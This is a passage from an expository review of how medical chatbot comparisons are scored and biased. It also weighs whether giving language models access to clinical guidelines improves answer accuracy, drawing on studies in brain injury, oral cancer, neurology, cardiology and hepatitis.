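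### The accuracy result

The accuracy scores have a milder form of the same problem. Li and colleagues compared the averages with a t-test for two independent groups, although both systems answered the same questions. A paired test would use the difference between the two systems' scores on each question, which cannot be calculated from the averages alone.

Based on a rough check using the standard deviations, the accuracy difference would remain significant in a paired test, and could even become stronger, unless the correlation between the two systems' scores was below about −0.3. A correlation that low would mean that GPT-4 generally scored low where the grounded system scored high. This is possible, because the raters picked a winner before they scored the answers and may have marked down the loser.

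Another reason for caution is that accuracy was one of four secondary measures, and testing more measures makes a significant difference more likely to appear by chance. A strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the published p-value of 0.023 is above that. The accuracy result is suggestive, but a second study would have to confirm it.

The differences in explainability and empathy, by contrast, are large enough to hold up under any reasonable choice of statistical test. But the ratings may reflect something about the answers other than the quality of the advice.

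### What the raters knew

The study did not blind the raters to which system had written each answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results subjective, but argue that blinding was impossible because the grounded system's answers contained guideline references.

This is true of the answers as they stood, but the researchers could have hidden the references until the raters had scored accuracy and empathy, then shown the references for the explainability rating. They would also have had to make the answers similar in length, because the raters could otherwise tell a 57-word answer from one several times as long.

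Something besides the references probably influenced the raters too. In all three printed examples, the fifth agent's output begins with a favourable verdict on the answer, such as "Yes, the answer is correct and appropriate". If the raters saw the output in this form, they read that the answer was correct just before they scored its accuracy, while the answers from GPT-4 alone had no such endorsement. The verdicts came from GPT-4, the same model that had written the answers.

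Two of the raters also appear to be study authors. The chief physician's initials, Z.J.F., match those of the second author, Zhang Jingfeng, and the senior physician's, L.Z.Z., match those of the first author, Li Zhenzhu. The nurse's initials match no author's. L.Z.Z. also chose the consensus document and helped to collect the questions. Someone who chose a document as the best guide to the subject will probably consider answers that follow it correct, even without meaning to favour the system.

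The article includes no statistic on how often the three raters agreed and no explanation of how they arrived at a single preference for each question. A majority vote, a discussion and an average of separate ratings can give different results, and in a discussion the chief physician's opinion might have carried more weight than the nurse's. With only 30 questions, a few changed preferences would matter. If GPT-4 had won three more, the result would have been 17 to 13.

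Li and colleagues also do not describe a reference answer for the accuracy scores. Every question came with an expert's answer, but they do not say whether the raters used it. An accuracy score of 3.8 may therefore mean agreement with the consensus, with that expert or with the rater's own opinion, and these could easily differ on hyperbaric oxygen or acupuncture.

### A baseline of 57 words

Both systems used GPT-4, but the guideline was only one of several differences between them. The grounded system also made several model calls per question, checked its own answer and quoted its source, while off-the-shelf GPT-4 received only the question.

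GPT-4's answers were also unusually short. It tends to write at length and does not typically answer a medical question with one word. The researchers may have prompted it to be brief, but the article does not include the prompt. Longer answers have more room for conditions, explanations and kind words, so some of the preference for the grounded system may be a preference for fuller answers.

If length alone explained the improvement, completeness should have improved the most, and it improved the least. However, much of the additional text was quotation, which the raters may not have counted as part of the answer. Replies saying that the system had found nothing would also have lowered its completeness score.

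The explainability result was almost certain from the start, because Li and colleagues assessed explainability by whether an answer referred to the original guideline text. The grounded system was designed to quote that text, while GPT-4 did not have it and nobody had asked it for sources. The empathy result is more puzzling, since the printed answers contain hardly any expressions of sympathy beyond "I am sorry", which is used to apologize for finding nothing.

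Three more tests would have helped separate these causes. The researchers could have asked GPT-4 for a full answer with sources, to show how much of the difference came from the short replies. They could have pasted the relevant guideline text into a single GPT-4 prompt, to find out whether the five agents added anything. They could also have run the answering and checking steps without the guideline, to measure the effect of those steps alone.

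### The authors' case, and what remains of it

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement in accuracy to the guideline, which they believe gave GPT-4 a clearer medical role and adapted its answers to Chinese practice. The adaptation to Chinese practice is a plausible explanation, because recommendations differ between countries and a model trained mostly on foreign texts may not give the advice a Chinese hospital would. But answers that fit the Chinese consensus better are more accurate only for users who should follow it.

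They also call the slower response acceptable because patients wait much longer to see someone at a hospital. That is reasonable for a patient with a question at home, but a clinician who asks many questions during a ward round might find nearly a minute per answer too slow. Newer models and a simpler design would reduce the delay.

Li and colleagues found that both systems gave incomplete answers, and they point out that no single guideline can cover a condition that involves so many medical specialties. For example, the advice missing on the thrombosis question exists in guidelines on blood clots. Adding those documents would help, but the system would then have to choose between guidelines, which they name as a problem for future research. They also call for trials at several hospitals before anyone relies on such a system.

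The study remains useful as an early demonstration, from 2024, that a small team could build a system that answers from a national consensus document, quotes the relevant passage and sometimes reports that it has found nothing. In the oxygen example, the system gave safer advice than GPT-4 alone. The scores also favoured the grounded system on all five measures, which is mild evidence that the raters found its answers more useful overall.

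The size of the advantage is a poor guide to current systems because it depends on a model that is now several generations old and on answers so brief that almost any fuller reply would have looked better.

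## How are the answers scored, and what can bias the scores?

Most of the problems in the brain-injury study are common in this field, because every comparison requires researchers to choose reference answers, a comparator, a rating scale and raters. Each choice can favour one system regardless of how good its advice is.

### Reference answers

When the questions and reference answers come from a guideline that only the grounded system has, the test mainly measures access to that document. The grounded system gets full marks for copying the right sentence, even if that sentence is out of date, while an off-the-shelf model loses marks for following a newer guideline or one from another country.

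Pistrițu, Pahomeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Acute-on-Chronic Pancreatitis*, asked six chatbots the exact questions from a position statement on flare-ups of chronic pancreatitis. Thirteen experts then rated, on a five-point scale, how similar each answer was to the statement's own answer. The researchers didn't give the statement to any of the chatbots, so none had an unfair advantage. But a chatbot that had the statement could have earned top marks by reciting it, even if the statement were wrong. Pistrițu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings measure perceived similarity, not factual correctness.

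If a hospital wants a tool that reports what its guideline says, the guideline is the right reference for scoring the tool's answers. But agreement with the guideline is not enough to support a claim that patients get better advice.

For *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), an ophthalmologist wrote reference answers to 400 questions from YouTube comments. These answers don't come from a document that one of the systems had access to, but they are one doctor's opinion.

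Answers can also be scored against hospital records. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a 2026 study in Nature, tested an agent on 574 simulated emergency patients and compared its decisions with what the hospital had done for the real patients. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the final diagnosis may depend on information that the emergency doctors did not have. Board-certified physicians who worked through the same simulation also differed from the records in 11.5% of their medication decisions. The reviewer thought that either several treatments were acceptable or the simulation had left out information the physicians needed. If several were acceptable, a high score partly reflects how closely the agent matched one hospital's habits.

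Many studies have no fixed reference for scoring answers. According to *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review of 137 articles, 64.5% of them used subjective judgement to define a successful answer.

### What else differs between the systems

Two systems built on the same model can still differ in their prompts, interfaces and form of answer, as in the brain-injury study. Some researchers leave such differences in place. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, explicitly compares five chatbot products as users find them rather than the underlying models.

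Testing chatbots in different languages can also bias the scores. In the pancreatitis study, the Russian chatbot Alice scored lowest, averaging 2.44 out of 5. Its questions and answers went through Google Translate, so some of the errors may have come from the translation.

Differences in instructions can have a much larger effect. One measure in the Nature study was the share of a patient's regular medicines prescribed on admission. The agent scored 94.6% and the physicians 5.1%. The agent's prompt told it to list every drug, while some physicians wrote "continue home meds", which is normal shorthand in an emergency department but counted as zero matches. The reviewer argued that the gap measured how well the agent followed its prompt, not clinical competence. The researchers replied that they had asked the physicians for actual prescriptions, but they rescored the shorthand as a full match.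 The agent still scored higher, but the original gap is not a valid measure of skill.

Blinding is difficult for other teams besides the one in the brain-injury study: Vollmer and colleagues tried it and found that it had failed.

### Scales that measure different things

"Accuracy" has no standard definition in these studies. In *Evaluation of performance of generative large language models for stroke care* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025), four doctors rated chatbot answers to stroke patients' questions from 1 to 100. *Performance of large language model in cross-specialty medical scenarios* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored diagnoses and treatment advice for 50 published cases. The table compares their rubrics with the one for the eye questions.

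| | Lee and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Bulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1–100, alignment with current guidelines | Diagnosis 0–10; treatment 0, 5 or 10 for guideline adherence | 1 if nothing is clinically wrong or contradicts the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Completeness | No separate scale | 0–2, as part of the diagnosis score | 1–3, by how many of the user's medical questions the answer addresses |
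| Hallucination | 1–100, where 100 means none | No separate scale | Counts as inaccurate if clinically wrong |
| Harm | No separate scale | No separate scale | No separate scale |

Suppose an answer recommends the right drug but leaves out a necessary follow-up blood test. Under the eye rubric, it could count as fully accurate, because an answer may omit details if everything in it is correct. Cui and colleagues would probably give it 5 out of 10, and a doctor using the stroke scale might choose 60 or 80. Converting these scores to percentages and averaging them would mix three different measurements.

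Raters can also misread the direction of a scale. In the stroke study, a high hallucination score means few hallucinations. ChatGPT-4o scored 66.7 for accuracy on prevention but only 27.8 for hallucination, so the same doctors apparently found its answers fairly well aligned with guidelines but full of false information. They may have been very strict about unverifiable statements, or some of them may have read the scale backwards.

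Coarse scales hide other problems. In the study by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4o's treatment recommendations had a median score of 10 out of 10, but the lower quartile was 0, so about a quarter or more of them scored 0.

None of the three rubrics has a scale for harm, which is hard to judge without the patient's full history. A practical substitute is to ask whether an error would change the diagnosis or treatment. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this criterion with 12 clinical reviewers, two for each pair of answers. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, so even this simpler question leaves a lot of room for judgement.

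### Agreement between raters

Researchers usually report how well their raters agree, because a score is of little use if it depends on who gives it. The simplest figure is the percentage of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. That can be misleading when nearly all the answers are good, since two raters who call almost everything correct will mostly agree even if they barely look. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

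kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here are two invented sets of 100 answers. In each set, the two raters disagree on ten answers, and each rater is stricter on five of them.

| | Both say correct | Both say wrong | Disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
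|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the answers are good | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Nearly all are good | 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |

In the second set, each rater calls 93 answers correct. If they assigned these verdicts at random, both would say "correct" for 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of answers and "wrong" for 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, so they would agree on 87% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. The raters disagree equally often in both sets, but in the second they rarely agree on which answers are wrong, and the wrong answers matter most. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong answers the sample contained.

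Researchers often use a weighted kappa for scales with more than two levels, because it counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement. The two raters in the study by Cui and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.9 for diagnosis and 0.8 for treatment.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) serves a similar purpose for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Pistrițu and colleagues report an ICC of 0.96, which they call excellent, but this is the reliability of an average over 13 experts, and averaging removes much of the noise. The standard conversion gives about 0.65 for a single expert, so scores from only one or two raters on the same task would be much less reliable. They also used the consistency version of the ICC, which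 ignores whether one expert is always stricter than another.

High agreement among raters does not make a score valid. Thirteen experts who compare answers with the same statement can agree closely on which answers resemble it, even if the statement is wrong. A bias shared by all raters, such as a preference for detailed answers, also increases agreement.

### Longer answers

In the pancreatitis study, the chatbots that wrote longer answers got higher ratings for similarity to the position statement. The correlation between average length and average rating was very strong (0.92), but the study included only six chatbots, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.99. Another limitation is that the chatbots were free versions from October 2024.

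The raters may have been impressed by length itself. Longer answers may also have covered more of the statement and deserved their ratings, or the better models may have happened to write more. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare ratings of long and short answers from the same model with the same medical content. Grounded systems often quote their sources at length, as in the brain-injury study, so a bias towards long answers would usually favour them.

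Scoring rules can favor excess in the same way. The Nature study at first measured how many of the recorded procedures the agent requested, with no penalty for unnecessary ones. After the reviewer objected, the researchers added precision (the share of requested procedures that were in the records) and a measure that counts an unnecessary procedure twice as heavily as a missed one. The agent still matched the records more closely than the physicians did. This result is much better evidence than the original score.

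### Language models as judges

Rating thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many researchers use an automated judge. Bulla and colleagues had 6,400 answers to score, from four models under four sets of instructions. Two language models compared each answer with the ophthalmologist's reference, and a third decided when they disagreed. To validate this, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee independently rated 640 of the answers by the same criteria. The table shows the kappa for each pair:

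| | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and trainee | Ophthalmologist and trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

On accuracy and empathy, the automated judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. It did worse on completeness, which requires working out how many medical questions a rambling comment contains and which of them the answer addresses. Automated completeness scores therefore deserve less trust.

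The accuracy figure probably makes the judge look more reliable than it is, for two reasons. The senior ophthalmologist wrote the reference answers that the judge used, so the two were likely to agree. The researchers also chose the sample so that the judge had called about half the answers wrong. This is a sensible way to study errors, but it resembles the first row of the invented example above. The judge called about 95% of all 6,400 answers accurate, so the kappa would probably be lower on a typical sample.

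A model used as a judge may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. In the Nature study, both the agent and its judges ran on GPT-4o, and the reviewer warned that the judges might score the agent's phrasing and style of reasoning above the physicians'. The reviewer suggested having clinicians rescore 10–20% of the cases or using a judge from another company. The researchers had a board-certified physician check each type of automated judgement. They report very high agreement and no tendency for the judges' mistakes to favour either side. The second result matters because even a judge that is right 95% of the time can pick the wrong winner if all its mistakes favour the same side.

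Bulla and colleagues avoided the problem by using judges from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta to score models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This doesn't remove biases that models from different companies share, such as position bias, in which the judge's choice between two answers depends on which comes first. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) dealt with position bias by running each comparison three times in each order and taking the majority verdict.

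### HealthBench and physician-written rubrics

General criteria such as "accurate" leave the judge to work out the right answer. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, instead has a list of specific criteria for each conversation, written by physicians. An answer earns points for content it should contain and loses points for content it should avoid. For the tongue cancer question, an answer might earn points for recommending a chest CT in stage III disease and lose points for telling every patient to have one. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of those available.

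*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 summaries against 41,180 of these criteria, one criterion at a time. About 70% of the criteria described content to include, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points here too.

OpenAI also published physicians' verdicts, so others can check the grader, GPT-4.1, against them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. Measured against the physicians, GPT-4.1 has a macro F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians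 about as well as they agree with each other.

The physicians in HealthBench did not agree very well, disagreeing in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found significant differences between their four doctors, perhaps because a scale from 1 to 100 leaves more room for personal standards than a yes-or-no criterion. Most of the variation in HealthBench was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases might therefore improve agreement somewhat, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

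A more serious weakness is that a rubric covers only what its writers anticipated. Farrow and colleagues took answers to HealthBench and two similar test sets, had a language model insert one medical error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric and grader. The score often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score. Clinical reviewers judged 80.3% of the time that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

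Criteria that check a specific fact are much better than broad ones at separating correct answers from hallucinated ones. In a separate test on 490 pairs of such answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. Among the hardest pairs, the share in which both answers scored the same rose from 3.6% to 39%. A guideline can supply facts to check, but no list of criteria can anticipate every hallucination. Checking each statement against retrieved sources caught some of the errors that the rubrics missed, though it also raised objections to the correct answers.

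Detailed rubrics are also expensive to write. Chen, Maiga and colleagues had language models generate them from retrieved medical evidence, and these rubrics covered 50.2% of the requirements in the physicians' rubrics. Coverage was lower without retrieval, but even with it the models cannot yet replace physicians.

### Reporting standards

Two checklists set out what researchers should disclose. The first, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), covers medical research with language models in general and has 19 main items. Under it, researchers should report the model's version and last training date, the prompts and settings, and the raters' qualifications and how well they agreed. Where applicable, they should also report how well an automated measure matches human judgement.

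CHART is a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise medical evidence. Huo, Collins and colleagues developed its 12 items with 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others (*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). Under CHART, researchers should define the reference standard, say whether the raters were blind to the chatbot's identity, and publish all prompts and answers. They should also report any checks for harmful or misleading answers and explain how they chose the sample size.

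These standards were needed because 99.3% of the 137 articles in the review did not give enough information to identify the model. Reporting is still patchy. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a 2026 review, found eight studies, none of which published its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* describes similar gaps in 23 studies of kidney medicine.

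A well-reported study can still be unsound, and Huo and colleagues stress that CHART is not a tool for judging quality. A study can follow CHART completely and still use questions and answers from a guideline that only one system had, although readers can then see the problem.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Who wrote the reference answers, and did one system have the document they came from?
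- Did both sides use the same model, prompt and answer format?
- How long were the answers, and did the researchers control for length?
- What does an answer need for full marks, and does it lose marks for dangerous or unnecessary advice?
- Could the raters tell which system wrote an answer, and had any of them helped to build the system or write the reference answers?
- Does the agreement figure describe single raters or an average, and how many bad answers did the sample contain?
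- If a language model did the scoring, did clinicians check it, and do its mistakes favour one side?
- Does the statistical test compare the two answers to each question as a pair?

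## Does guideline access make the same model more accurate?

Guideline access usually makes a model more accurate when the guideline contains the answer and the search finds it. The improvement tends to be large for weaker models and small for stronger ones. In a few tests, retrieval made answers worse. The most careful comparison so far is by Vollmer and colleagues, on the German oral cancer guideline.

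### Five models with and without the guideline

In the first round, three oral surgeons rated Vollmer and colleagues' custom GPT-5 chatbot an average of 3.80 out of 5 for accuracy, while the four models without the guideline scored between 2.54 and 2.86. Much of this gap probably came from differences between the models. ConsensusGPT also runs on GPT-5 but searches the scientific literature instead of the guideline. It scored 3.50, and the difference between the two GPT-5 systems could be due to chance.

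In the second round, five models each answered the same 50 questions with and without retrieval from the guideline. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored each answer for accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations. Anthropic, which developed the judge, made none of the tested models. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but no information about which model had answered or whether it had used the guideline.

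| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
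| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
| All five | – | – | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% |

On this scale, 3 means partly correct with key information missing, and 4 means mostly correct with minor errors. The three weaker models' scores rose from between 3 and 4 to somewhat above 4.

Vollmer and colleagues treat the rise in groundedness, from 0% to at least 51%, and the success rate of the search as their strongest evidence, because software calculates both from the logs without human or model judgement. They acknowledge that the model without the guideline had to score 0% on groundedness, because it had no retrieved passages to cite. Neither figure measures whether the answers are right. The evidence on accuracy comes from the automated judge and the human raters, and both have weaknesses.

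### Why the stronger models gained less

The gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. One reason may be a ceiling effect, since GPT-5 started at 4.18 and could gain at most 0.82 points, while Mistral could gain 1.60. But this does not seem to be the only reason, because Mistral made 59% of its possible gain and GPT-5 only 37%.

Retrieving the guideline raised the five models' scores from between 3.40 and 4.18 to between 4.34 and 4.48. This almost removed the differences between them, so the size of each gain depended mainly on how well the model did without the guideline. On these questions, a fairly small open model with the guideline did about as well as GPT-5 with the guideline, which matters to a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers.

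The stronger models gained more on a further 25 questions about the same guideline. GPT-5 improved by 0.64 points (0.21 to 1.07) and DeepSeek by 1.24, while the five models averaged a gain of 1.11. Vollmer and colleagues selected these questions directly from the guideline's recommendations, which may have made them harder to answer from memory and easier to look up. Weighting the two sets by their number of questions gives GPT-5 an overall gain of about 0.4 points. Guideline access therefore probably helps GPT-5 with such questions, but 50 of them were too few to distinguish a modest gain from none.

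They also ran the pipeline on a second German guideline, about jawbone damage caused by drugs that slow bone loss. On 20 questions, accuracy rose by 1.07 points on average and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%. The team, the specialty and the pipeline were the same, so this is only weak evidence that the result holds in other fields.

### Answer length and missed evidence

Retrieval made the answers shorter, unlike in the brain-injury study. They averaged 264 words with the guideline and 484 without it, and the grounded answer was longer in only 10 of 250 pairs. After a statistical adjustment for length, the average gain was still 0.48 points (0.22 to 0.73). This adjustment may understate the benefit of retrieval, because having the right passage can shorten an answer by letting the model leave out guesswork.

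Vollmer and colleagues also tested DeepSeek by giving it the correct guideline section directly, without the search. Its accuracy score was 4.08 without the guideline, 4.44 with the search and 4.96 with the correct section, and it produced no hallucinations in that last test. Using the search therefore produced less than half of the accuracy gain that came from supplying the correct section.

Failed searches explain only part of the shortfall. The difference between 4.96 and 4.44 amounts to 26 points over 50 questions. The search missed the right section for about 8% of questions, or roughly four. Even if each of those answers had dropped from 5 to 1, they would account for only 16 points. DeepSeek must also have lost points on questions where the search found the right section. Perhaps the other passages made its answers worse, or the search returned only part of the right section.

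### Raters who recognised the grounded answers

The three oral surgeons also rated the answers in the second round, and their scores showed an average gain of 0.61 points, almost the same as the judge's 0.64. This may not be independent confirmation, because the surgeons could tell which answers came from a model with the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues used software to remove all citations from the answers, then asked the surgeons to guess whether the model had used the guideline for each one. The surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

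A surgeon who expects guideline-based answers to be better may unintentionally score them higher, and this effect cannot be subtracted from the result. The guesses do not prove that this happened. The surgeons had the reference answer next to each response, so an exactly correct recommendation grade strongly suggested that a response was guideline-based, but it also deserved a high score. Length was probably another clue. The experiment cannot separate bias towards guideline-based answers from recognition of good answers.

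The surgeons' standards changed between rounds. They gave the custom chatbot an average of 3.80 in the first round and 4.78 in the second. That 0.98-point shift is larger than the effect of guideline access.

The automated judge is not fully independent either, because Vollmer and colleagues validated it against the same three surgeons. Its close agreement with them could mean that it shares their bias. Vollmer and colleagues argue that a preference for the style of grounded answers should have raised every model's score by a similar amount, whereas the gains were concentrated in the weaker models. They concede that a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. The evidence that guideline access improves answers to these questions is good, but the figure of 0.64 should not be taken as precise.

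### Two conflicting hallucination rates

In the first round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in 7.3% of the custom chatbot's answers (11 of 150) but only 1.3% of Mistral's (2 of 150), although Mistral did not have the guideline. In the second round, the judge flagged a much higher share of Mistral's answers without the guideline (36%).

The surgeons labelled only two of Mistral's answers as hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with their own accuracy scores. Mistral averaged 2.63, and a score of 2 meant "mostly incorrect". The definition of hallucination included any claim that contradicted the reference answer, so far more than two answers should have qualified. The surgeons probably reserved the label for obvious inventions, which a poor but vague answer may not contain. The custom chatbot also gave them more details to check. It cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, often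 with chapter numbers and evidence levels, while Mistral cited a specific source in 9.3%.

The fall from 42% to 4% in the hallucination rate measured by the judge is the better estimate because it compares each model with itself under one definition. But 42% probably overstates how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use. The instructions told every model to give recommendation grades where possible. A model without the guideline often has to guess the grades, and a wrong guess could count as a hallucination. That error would not arise if someone asked only whether to order a chest CT.

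### Tests on other guidelines

Researchers have found large gains on other guidelines too, and the gains depend on how the guideline is prepared. In an early example, Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 Turbo 20 questions about a European hepatitis C guideline. They improved the guideline's format in stages:

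| What the model received | All questions correct | Questions about tables correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43% | 28% |
| Guideline as published | 67% | 44% |
| Cleaned text, tables as data files | 78% | 60% |
| Consistent structure, tables rewritten as lists | 90% | 96% |
| The same with tailored instructions | 99% | 96% |

Access to the published guideline raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, and better formatting and instructions raised it by another 32, to 99%. That final figure may be too high, because every stage was tested on the same 20 questions and the final version may suit them particularly well.

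In *Natural Language Programming in Medicine*, Vaid, Lampert and colleagues (2024) tested agents on real cases in a simulated hospital. Their GPT-4 agent scored 20% higher on average for following guidelines when it could retrieve guideline text. But the software released the text only if the agent had already named the correct diagnosis, so the result applies to the next steps for a patient whose disease the agent has identified.

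*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025) reports a larger test in neurology, with 130 questions written from 13 American guidelines and each asked four times. With access to the guidelines, GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers rose from 60% to 87%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. Its answers also became more consistent, with ratings varying between repeats for 15 questions instead of 33.

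Half of the questions tested knowledge, and the other half were invented patient cases. The grounded system answered 92% of the knowledge questions correctly but 82% of the cases, a wider gap than GPT-4o showed by itself. Masanneck and colleagues think the search was less precise for cases because their wording is less like the guideline's. For example, a question about "treatment of neuroborreliosis" shares its key term with the guideline, while a description of a hiker with facial weakness may not include that term.

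In their test of the German stroke and carotid guidelines, Vach and colleagues compared only one model with and without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, answered 17 of 85 questions correctly without retrieval and 49 with it. Even with retrieval, the other 36 answers were inaccurate or wrong.

*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (2025) is probably the most extreme test of outdated knowledge. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues questioned GPT-4 within days of the release of a new World Health Organization guideline on hepatitis B, using five vignettes for which the new advice differed from the old. One patient had a viral level of 3,000 units per millilitre, which was below the old treatment threshold of 20,000 but above the new one of 2,000. Seven physicians judged whether each answer agreed with the new guideline. On average, they said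 yes to 51% of the answers GPT-4 gave without the document and 91% of those it gave with the whole PDF attached.

This is good evidence that a supplied guideline can override a model's old knowledge, but weak evidence of how much guidelines help on average, because the researchers chose only cases where the advice had changed. They also asked each question without the guideline and then again with it in the same chat, so the second answer may have benefited from the first attempt.

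### Cardiology exams

In most of these tests, researchers wrote the questions from the same guidelines they gave the system. Exam questions are a stricter test because they are not written around one system's documents. Multiple-choice answers also need no human raters, so blinding is not a problem.

Radke and colleagues used 306 practice questions for the European cardiology exam. Their system, which searches European cardiology guidelines, scored 73.5%, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The system also had detailed instructions for working through multiple-choice questions and used several other models, so this is not a strict within-model comparison. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because no whole number of correct answers out of 306 gives GPT-4's published score of 62.26%, but 198 out of 318 does, and the scores by topic also add up to 318 questions. The 12 extra questions could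 change GPT-4's score by 2.4 points at most, so the system would still be ahead.

In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested each of 14 models on 449 practice questions for the American exam, with and without a search of 123 guideline and textbook documents. All 14 scored higher with the search, and nine of the gains were significant. The table shows six of the models.

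| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 |

The last three gains could be due to chance. The weakest models tended to gain most, as in the oral cancer test, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained twice as much as Mistral Large 2 despite starting higher. Retrieval also corrected Llama's tendency to choose answer A, so its gain does not reflect medical knowledge alone.

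### One model, three different results

GPT-4o was tested in three of these comparisons, and its results show how much the gain depends on the match between the questions and the documents. The third is the large expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues, who also tested accuracy on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| Test | Questions | Documents searched | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval |
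|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masanneck and colleagues | Written from 13 neurology guidelines | The same guidelines | 60% | 87% |
| Tarabanis and colleagues | Cardiology exam practice | 123 cardiology guidelines and textbooks | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | General exam practice | Research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia and guidelines | 71.1% | 70.5% |

The match between questions and documents is a plausible explanation, because a search works best when someone has already chosen the right document. But the tests also differ in other ways, including the form of the answers, so it is not the only possible one.

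A single average does not show this variation. Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright, which pooled comparisons of language models with and without retrieval on biomedical tasks. The overall odds ratio was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this ratio would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, but from 90% to only 92%.

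The neurology result corresponds to an odds ratio of about 4.3, and the result on general exam questions corresponds to one slightly below 1. The pooled figure is reasonable evidence that retrieval helps on average, but it is a poor predictor of how much retrieval will help any particular system.

### Two results against guideline access

Guideline access did not improve patient leaflets in a Chinese test. *Comparison of artificial intelligence-generated and physician-generated patient education materials* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared leaflets on early diabetic kidney disease that three models wrote with and without an American diabetes guideline attached. Seven specialists rated the leaflets without knowing who or what had written them. They found no significant difference between ERNIE Bot 4.0's two versions. They rated GPT-4o's leaflet less complete with the guideline,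 and ChatGLM4's less complete and less safe, although they agreed that none of the leaflets would harm patients.

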